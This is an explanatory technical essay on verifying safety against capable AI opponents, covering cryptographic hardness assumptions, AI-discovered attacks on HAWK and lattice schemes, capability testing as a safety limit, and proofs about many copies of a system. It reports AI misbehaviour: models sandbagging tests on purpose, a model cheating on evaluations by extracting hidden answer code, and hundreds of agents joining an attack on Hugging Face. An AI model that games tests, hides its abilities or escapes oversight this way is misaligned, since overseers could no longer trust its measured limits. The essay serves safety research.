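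Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanized Proofs of Adversarial Complexity and Application to Universal Composability*, added this accounting to EasyCrypt, a program that checks cryptographic proofs. They used a Hoare logic, a system for proving that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Their version can also be used to prove upper limits on the code's running time and number of queries. They proved the logic sound and used it to state exact relationships between an attacker's running time and its chance of success, which no earlier tool of this kind had done.

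In such a proof, the attacker is an unknown program with declared limits. Suppose A takes at most 2⁸⁰ steps of its own and makes at most 2³⁰ queries, and B needs 2¹⁰ steps to answer each query. B then takes at most 2⁸⁰ + 2⁴⁰ steps, practically the same as A. The checker can confirm this without knowing what A does, much as the worst-case proof for the two servers covered opponents whose methods nobody could understand.

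A machine-checked security proof still assumes that the problem it relies on is hard. In *EasyUC*, for example, EasyCrypt checked a proof that a key-agreement protocol combined with one-time-pad encryption gives secure communication. The proof assumes, without proving it, that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard.

### Logics for agents with small budgets

Researchers on multi-agent systems have limited opponents in another way. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in the 1990s. It can express statements such as "this group of agents has a strategy to bring about an outcome whatever the others do". Model checking, which tests whether such a statement is true of a given model, takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the size of the formula.

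In the resource-bounded version by Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues (2010), each action uses a set amount of resources, and the statement includes a limit on the total. A verifier can then check whether an attacker can reach the confidential records with at most b guesses. If the code never changes, an attacker needs 1,000 guesses to be sure of success. The statement "the attacker has no winning strategy" is therefore true at 999 guesses, although the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. A verifier can avoid this error by letting the attacker choose the outcome of every chance event, but then a single guess is enough to win. A safety guarantee needs one of the later versions of the logic that include probabilities.

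If actions only use up resources, checking stays manageable for a small number of resource types. It becomes much harder when actions can also produce resources, as when an agent earns money or takes over more computers. For one logic that allows this, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, and for some richer logics no algorithm can always decide it. An AI system that can rent servers with money it has earned is an example of this harder case.

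In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano limit the size of a strategy. A strategy is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and its size is the number of symbols in the conditions. Checking takes polynomial time if the maximum size is fixed. If the maximum is part of the input, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

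This limit on strategy size was designed for people, who are bad at carrying out complicated plans. It suits questions such as whether an ordinary customer can use the gateway safely, but it may not reduce the harm an opponent can do. In the game with two servers, the strategy "if outside, break in; otherwise, search server A" has size 2. Against a verified system that tosses a coin, it does as much harm as any strategy could, 4.4% over three days.

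Neither logic limits how much an agent computes when choosing a strategy. The resource-bounded logic counts only the resources that actions use, and the logic of natural ability counts only the size of the finished strategy. "Send this string to the server" is a very short strategy, even if the string exploits a flaw that takes years to find. Only the cryptographers' bound t includes the work of finding the flaw.

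### When the opponent finds a better algorithm

The bound on t protects a scheme only if the hard problem takes more than t steps. Nobody has proved this for any widely used public-key scheme. A **hardness assumption** is a conjecture that no algorithm solves a problem within some number of steps, and the evidence for it is that experts have tried for years to find one and failed. That evidence is weaker against a capable AI system, which might find such an algorithm without any extra hardware.

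HAWK is a proposed method for signing messages so that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge the signatures. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years at NIST, the American standards institute, when a weakness was reported in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The person supervising it wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

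The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the grid of points on which it is built. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find one. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one rejected it too early while the other made it work. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the full attack then recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

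Saving 26 bits is equivalent to more than 11 years of fivefold annual growth in hardware. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to regain the intended security. HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after the announcement because the longer keys would remove its advantage over its rivals, according to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026). The damage seems specific to HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack doesn't transfer to the related scheme Falcon, which relies on a different hard problem.

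Older and better-studied designs have held up. Anthropic's model also attacked AES, the world's most widely used cipher, but only in a weakened form with seven of its ten rounds. It made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, but the attack still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At first the model dismissed progress as impossible, and the researcher had to keep prompting it to look for new ideas. It found the attack within a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right.

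Later in 2026, AI systems attacked two much broader assumptions. According to the first, the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that two of the researchers who had proposed it joined a group to review the work, but warned that their participation wasn't a certification. Anthropic posted its own proof, and a month later a simpler one appeared, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

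Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to help. So the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) may be false while every practical conclusion people drew from it remains true.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which underlie NIST's new standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures). In its simplest form the algorithm takes about n^(c·log n) steps, where n is a size parameter and c is a constant. This grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. Both standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the algorithm takes about 2^(64c) steps. With c = 16 that is 2¹⁰²⁴, and with c = 2 it would be 2¹²⁸. Only the smaller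 constant would worry users of the standards, even though the growth rate is the same for both.

In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of 21 cryptographers estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. They note that the standards reach higher security by adding more components of size 256, while the speed-up comes from making each component larger. They expect the attack to improve, but don't know whether any improvement will reach practical sizes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users to change nothing for now, but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys.

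The proofs come with machine-checkable versions in Lean. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by early December no human mathematician had independently checked them, and only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

HAWK shows why a verifier should care more about concrete numbers than growth rates. The best attack on it still takes exponential time, so an asymptotic analysis would have shown no change, yet the smallest version was broken on a single server. The attacks on 3-SAT and module lattices changed the growth rates but broke nothing that anyone uses.

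AI research may also produce proofs that some problems are hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that certain easily defined polynomials can't be computed efficiently by arithmetic operations. OpenAI also claims to have found the lowest possible growth rate in the number of operations needed to multiply matrices, with a proof that no arithmetic method can beat it. These results don't yet help a verifier, because they cover only methods built from arithmetic operations, while an attacker can manipulate individual bits. They also describe growth rates, not the number of operations needed at a given size.

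### What the verifier can still claim

The earlier formula for incomplete lists of actions also applies to hardness assumptions. If r is the probability that the opponent knows an algorithm good enough to break the scheme, the overall risk is at most ε + r. For a 128-bit key and a year of trials at 10¹⁸ a second, ε is about one in 10¹³, but nobody could defend a value of r anywhere near that small. Even an optimistic guess of one in 10,000 is a billion times larger than ε.

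Published research is also a poor guide to r when the opponent is an AI system. Cryptographers learned of the HAWK and lattice attacks because Anthropic disclosed them. A misaligned system or a hostile state that found a better algorithm would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the verifier cannot assume that the best published attack is the best one the opponent has.

Defenders can reduce r by combining two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. According to Martin, ML-KEM now protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually paired with an older algorithm. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) put the share at over 35% of human web traffic a year earlier. If each scheme failed independently with probability 5%, both would fail with probability 0.25%. But an AI system good enough to break one may be good enough to break the other,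 so the failures aren't independent, and in the worst case the combined risk is still 5%. A large quantum computer is also known to be able to break the older algorithm, which would leave only ML-KEM.

The review group recommends continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and building systems that let engineers replace an algorithm quickly. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to the new key-agreement methods and until the end of 2031 for signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Quick replacement protects future messages and shortens how long each hardness assumption has to hold, but it doesn't protect messages that an opponent has already recorded.

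A verifier needs no hardness assumption for some protections. The gateway's random code is one of these, as long as the opponent can test codes only by submitting them to the gateway. With a 128-bit code, the company wouldn't need the limit of five guesses. One-time-pad encryption, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, also needs no hardness assumption, but the two sides must first share all the key material in secret.

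### Harms with no hard problem behind them

A limit on computation protects an encrypted message because cryptographers have linked reading the message to solving a hard problem. A similar proof that a limit of t steps stops an AI system from persuading an employee to reveal the code would have to turn any successful persuader into an algorithm that solves a hard problem, such as factoring large numbers, in about as many steps. Nobody has such a reduction, and there is no reason to expect one. Some sentence may well persuade the employee, and finding it may take little computation.

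Trying every possible key also takes far more computation than human-level thought does. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the human brain, given the right software, though he stressed how uncertain this was. On that estimate, an hour of human-level thought takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can perform in about an hour. Trying every 128-bit key takes more than 10³⁸ trials. A limit of 10³⁰ operations would keep the key safe but still allow the opponent more than 20 million years of human-level thought about how to trick the person who holds it.

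Proofs that many planning problems are hard do little to limit an attacker, because they concern the hardest cases and often the best possible answer, while an attacker needs only one plan that works well enough. For example, deciding who wins from a given Go position on an arbitrarily large board takes exponential time under one common set of rules. KataGo still plays better than any human on ordinary hardware, and the adversary that beat it at superhuman settings needed only about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

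The same applies to finding bugs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a flaw, but an attacker needs only one flaw in one program. Programmers leave flaws by accident, so nothing makes them as hard to find as a random key. In Anthropic's earlier work, Mythos Preview found weaknesses in several major cryptographic libraries, and the errors were in the code, not in the algorithms.

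Engineers can sometimes design a system so that causing a harm requires solving a hard computational problem. If a machine opens a valve only when it receives a command with a valid digital signature, an opponent that wants to open the valve from outside has to forge a signature, so the cryptographic bound on forgery also applies to opening the valve. This works only if the signature check has no flaw and there is no other way to open the valve, which calls for the verified software and action limits described earlier. The person with the signing key can still make a mistake or be deceived. The proof needs a separate bound on the chance of that, which no hardness assumption provides.

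## Using measured capability as a limit

Action limits and computational limits do little to restrict open-ended skills such as persuading an employee or finding a software flaw, but people can test for these skills. Testers measure what the strongest available AI systems can do and add a margin for error and progress. The modeller leaves any capability beyond this limit out of the world model. Σ then contains every policy, however hostile, that a system within the limit could carry out.

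Developers already argue this way about their own systems. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an **inability argument**, in which the developer claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

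*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies the argument to cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, fixes the test conditions and connects the results to the claim. The argument is strongest when the test task is a step that no attacker could skip. If the only way to steal the company's records is through the gateway, a system that can't get past the gateway can't steal them. But failure at the gateway shows little if a thief could also get the records by phoning an employee.

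### From a test result to a limit

Suppose the gateway runs on ordinary, unverified software. Specialists hired by the company found a way to break in after 400 hours of work. The strongest AI systems can carry out attacks that take such specialists up to 50 hours. The engineers want to leave "break the gateway's software" out of the model.

| Step | In the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The strongest system that testers could get manages 50-hour attacks | Measurement, with statistical error |
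| Best effort to draw out ability | Better tools, instructions or training wouldn't raise the 50 hours | Judgement |
| Margin | A 400-hour attack, eight times as long, is out of reach | Judgement |
| Expiry date | No system will close the gap before a stated date | Judgement, from a trend |
| World model | Without the break-in, "checked" carries a risk of at most 0.5% a day | Proof |

Let c be the probability that at least one of the first four steps is wrong. As with incomplete lists of actions, the overall risk is then at most ε + c, so c can be at most 0.5%.

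The second step gets little time in practice. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks, with ten business days of access, and didn't intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold. Somebody who stole the model could work on it for months. Failed tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that fails a task ten times out of ten may still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

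### Working out the expiry date

If ability doubles every d months and testers have underrated it by a factor of e, an m-fold margin lasts d·log₂(m/e) months. With a doubling every four months and perfect testing, an eightfold margin is three doublings and lasts 12 months. If testers underrated ability by a factor of two, the same margin lasts eight months.

The best-known trend behind such a figure is in METR's **time horizon**, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length.

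Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) uses four months.

| Doubling time | Eightfold margin lasts | The same, if testers missed a factor of two |
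|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 89 days | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 months (if progress doubles in speed from four) | 6 months | 4 months |

The last row is a guess, but some evidence supports it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. *METR Time Horizons* instead predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a sizeable share of their computing for reinforcement learning.

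Steady acceleration shortens long certificates most. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an eightfold margin lasts 10.8 months instead of 12, and a 64-fold margin lasts 18.7 months instead of 24. At this rate of acceleration, no margin lasts longer than 40 months.

### How much an eightfold margin excludes

A 50% horizon is an odd basis for a safety limit, because an attacker doesn't need to succeed half the time. Suppose a system's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On METR's type of curve, doubling the length of a task then halves the odds of success. A system with a 50% horizon of 50 hours would break into the 400-hour gateway with odds of one to eight, or about 11% of the time.

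The chance of success falls to 1% on a task 99 times as long as the horizon, or 4,950 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that length grows eightfold in a year, to about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of work for one expert. METR has no tasks anywhere near that long, so nobody knows whether the curve holds there.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success less than they would if the attempts were independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. So the 11% may partly mean that one gateway in nine would be breached on every attempt. That rate is still far above the company's tolerance.

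### Recent results

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Until spring 2026, the best model completed 16 steps on average. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, but a modeller who had treated the 16-step average as a twofold safety margin would have lost that margin in a single release.

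Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, so a small rise in a score may be a trivial gain or a huge one. Hours of human work are a better scale than steps, but they can't measure things no human has done, such as Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK.

Forecasts of time horizons measured in hours have also been wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate had gone from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide,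 from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

An eightfold margin on a 12-hour horizon gives a ceiling of 96 hours, which models would reach in a year if the horizon doubles every four months. If the true horizon was 66 hours, they would reach the ceiling in about two months. The ceiling may already have been too low for some work. Ammann cites a test in which Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job the testers estimated at 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering, or 80 to 680 hours.

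METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

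Most estimates for the most recent models are indirect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164, which by Naam's rule makes its 80% horizon about 1.5 times as long. The strongest available system therefore depends on the skill, and testers who examined only the overall leader would set the limit too low for software engineering. Naam also reports Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on a similar index, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

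Naam himself argues that such numbers badly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds that, at 80% success, AI models handle research tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while the benchmark trend implies tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

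For a safety limit, overstating the other system's ability is safer than understating it. But the margin is smaller than the ratios suggest. A program can check whether a break-in worked, as it can check METR's coding tasks, so the coding results are probably the better guide to attacks on the gateway. Agents are also catching up on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. The length of task they can complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

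### Where the measurement fails

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
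|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Applying an eightfold margin to the first value would give a ceiling of 90 hours, a third of the last value. Neither value suits a safety limit. Counting cheating as failure ignores real skill at getting round barriers, which an attacker needs, but counting it as success credits the model with 270-hour projects when it may only have found the answer key, which a real target doesn't have.

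Part of the difficulty is that the tests are now too easy to measure the most capable systems. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used for Sol. When a system solves nearly every task, the results give only a lower limit on its ability, but a verifier needs an upper limit.

#### Deliberate underperformance

A system may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call **sandbagging**. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. If a misaligned system hides its ability this way, the limit will be set below what the system can actually do. The method is therefore least reliable for misaligned systems, where it matters most.

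Further training can reveal a skill that a model hides during testing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt included a password, and found that training them further on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back. But testers can rarely train a rival's system.

The alternative is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning, together with OpenAI's answers to a checklist, helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. This gets harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The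 same researchers' earlier median forecast was just over seven minutes by 2028.

#### Untested systems and many agents

Testers can measure only the systems they have access to. METR says that its published horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and it has skipped several recent ones. From August to October 2026 it examined unreleased systems inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see from public models alone. If the best private system is four months, or one doubling, ahead of the best public one,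 that lead uses up one of the three doublings that an eightfold margin allows.

Time horizons also do not measure what many agents can do together. METR counts only work that cannot be split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. Suppose that the specialists spent 395 of their 400 hours reading files one by one in search of a flaw, and five exploiting it. A system with a five-hour horizon and enough copies could do all of it in an afternoon. The modeller should therefore compare the horizon with the longest stretch of work that one agent has to do in sequence, which may be far shorter than the whole job. The modeller also cannot assume that agents work separately. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

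### What an operator or regulator could claim

Even so, testing is the only one of the limits that covers open-ended skills. For example, testers can measure how often the best systems talk volunteers into revealing a code. People can also discover errors in the results and correct them in the next round of tests.

METR already makes claims of roughly this form. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because the model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) was on trend. The risks were that a model might automate AI research, or copy itself and survive outside anyone's control. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to rely on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR also warns against treating such an evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended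 on confidential information.

A regulator with its own access to AI systems could state that no system its staff had tested by a given date could carry out a specified kind of attack with the listed tools and number of attempts. It could add that it expects this to hold for three months. An operator could then use the statement as a dated assumption in its world model.

An eightfold margin can support the claim for about three months at most. If capability doubles every two months, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 in that time. If private systems are one doubling ahead of the tested ones, that would take up another factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.4 for everything the testers missed. Even then, the claim is only that the attack is unlikely, and no track record of such forecasts justifies putting c below 0.5%. The claim might support a tolerance of 10%, or back up a limit that holds for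 other reasons.

Renewal corrects errors in the trend, but it doesn't make the gateway harder to break into. If the break-in still takes 400 hours and the best systems go from 50 hours to 400 in a year, the margin is gone and the regulator has no grounds for renewal. To keep an eightfold margin, the company would have to double the work of breaking in every four months. For a cipher, that takes one more key bit each time. Nobody knows how to do the same for ordinary software, or for an employee's resistance to persuasion, so at some point the modeller has to put the attack back into Σ.

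## Copies of the verified system and systems whose code is known

A measured limit expires because testers know the other system only by its results. A verifier that has the other system's program needs no forecast and can shrink Σ to the single policy that the program carries out.

A developer has the easiest access to the code of its own AI system. Companies run many copies of one system, and the copies may send each other work. A proof about one copy then has to account for how the others behave, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

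### Promises that depend on each other

**Assume-guarantee reasoning** means proving each component safe, assuming that the others meet their own guarantees. Suppose the company runs a copy of the verified system in each of two offices. Each copy must guarantee that it never sends the other a message containing a confidential record. A copy may quote an incoming message in its reply, so it can meet this guarantee only if it never receives a record. The proof for each copy therefore assumes that the other meets its guarantee.

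Two statements of the form "I am safe if you are" don't imply that either party is safe, because both statements also hold when neither is. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two processes to show when the inference is valid. One repeatedly sets a number c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both numbers start at 0.

If each process is required to keep its number at 0, each meets the requirement as long as the other does, and both numbers do stay at 0. If each process is required to eventually set its number to 1, each again meets the requirement if the other does, because it would copy the 1. But neither number ever changes, so neither process meets this second requirement.

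The circular argument is valid for promises that can be broken only at a particular moment, such as "always 0". Computer scientists call these safety properties. If the processes broke such a promise, the first to do so would break it while the other was still keeping its own, and the first process's proof rules that out. This reasoning doesn't apply to "eventually 1", because no process breaks that promise at a particular moment, so neither can be the first to break it.

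*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) had already specified each process in a network by a pair of assertions, and *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) used induction on the number of messages sent. In the two offices, the first message contains no record, because its sender has received nothing. If the first n messages contain no record, the sender of the next message has not received one, so its proof applies and that message contains no record either.

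Suppose copy A promises only that "if B sends no record today, I send none today". A could leak a record at noon, B could quote it in a reply at one o'clock, and A would have kept its promise because B did send a record. To prevent this, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. Each copy must also promise only what it controls. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, point out that the rule fails if both promises are the same statement, such as "no record appears in the shared log". Each proof would then show only that the log is clean if the log is clean.

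The argument also works with probabilities. Suppose each of N copies breaks its promise with probability at most ε while the others are still keeping theirs. If any copy breaks its promise, some copy must be the first, so the probability that any promise is broken is at most Nε. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a circular rule for models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. The rule's conclusion holds for the probability values at which all the separate proofs hold.

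According to *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), several circular rules are sound but can't establish every true property of a combined system. Circular rules also need a guarantee from everyone who can send a message. The company's customers have given none, so each copy's proof still has to cover whatever a customer might send.

### Cars that follow the same rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies this kind of argument to traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its basic rule sets the gap that a car must keep behind the car in front:

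d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes only at the modest rate b. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time has passed.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

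That gap is enough only if the front car never slows at more than 8 m/s². A car that hits something stops much faster, and if it stopped dead, the car behind would need 81.5 m. Each car's safety therefore depends on the car ahead not crashing, and on a ring road this dependence is circular. Induction over time avoids the circularity. Suppose that all the cars start with safe gaps and follow the rule, and that a first collision occurs. Until then no car had crashed, so none had braked harder than 8 m/s², and every gap was sufficient. This contradicts the assumption that a collision occurred, so the cars never collide.

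A car with several neighbours can also follow the rule, because each neighbour only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car can obey the lowest limit. The paper adds similar rules for moving sideways, giving way and driving past places where pedestrians may be hidden.

The conclusion fails if one driver ignores the rules. RSS then determines which driver is to blame, not whether anyone gets hurt. The conclusion can also fail when every car runs the right program. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road, the required gap rises to 117 m. Every car that reaches the ice will brake less hard than the rules require, and the software on all of them may make the same mistake about the road.

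### Any number of copies

A proof about one copy of a system may not hold when there are many copies. The gateway accepts five guesses a day at a three-digit code, which keeps the risk of a correct guess at 0.5%. If the company opens more gateways with the same code and each allows five guesses, the risk is 1% with two gateways, which is exactly the tolerance, and 1.5% with three, which exceeds it.

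The engineers can make all the gateways share one counter. Each gateway reads the counter, tests the guess if the total is below five, and then adds one. Checking a single gateway doesn't reveal the flaw in this design, which is that two gateways can both read 4 before either adds one, and so let through a sixth guess. A thousand gateways that read 0 at the same instant let through a thousand guesses, enough to try every code. The limit of five holds for any number of gateways if each one reads the counter and adds one in a single uninterruptible step before it tests a guess.

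**Parameterised verification** automates the search for such proofs. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, 2016) describes agents by templates and lets the number of agents vary. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, because a group of agents can together simulate an arbitrary computer. For certain kinds of interaction, though, the paper gives procedures for finding a **cutoff**, a number such that a specification that holds for up to that many agents also holds for any larger number. Cutoffs exist because identical agents with few internal states can affect each other in only a limited number of ways, so beyond some point an extra agent can only repeat what another could have done.

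The model checker MCMAS-P implements the method. Its agents are small finite-state machines, so it suits the protocol that copies of an AI system follow, such as the shared counter, but not the neural network inside each copy.

### When copies fail together

Suppose each of a thousand copies has a proven daily failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶. The probability that at least one copy fails on a given day is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³, whether or not the failures are independent. But dependence matters a great deal when harm requires several failures at once. The table treats each bound as the actual failure rate.

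| Event | Independent failures | Identical failures | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1,000 copies fails | about 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| At least ten of them fail | about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both copies in a cross-check are wrong | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

The last row describes a gateway that opens only if two copies of the verified system both judge a request genuine. Each copy wrongly approves one fraudulent request in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the pair approves one in a million. If they make the same errors, the second copy adds no protection. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the pair approves about one in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure.

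Two copies that receive the same request and use no randomness make identical errors, so an attacker who finds a request that fools one can fool both. Different programs also share errors, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a problem based on missile defence, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, about ten times as many inputs as independent errors would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

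*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another and found that pairs of language models, too, often gave the same answer when both were wrong. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced a connection between them.

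In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but voting couldn't reliably identify it.
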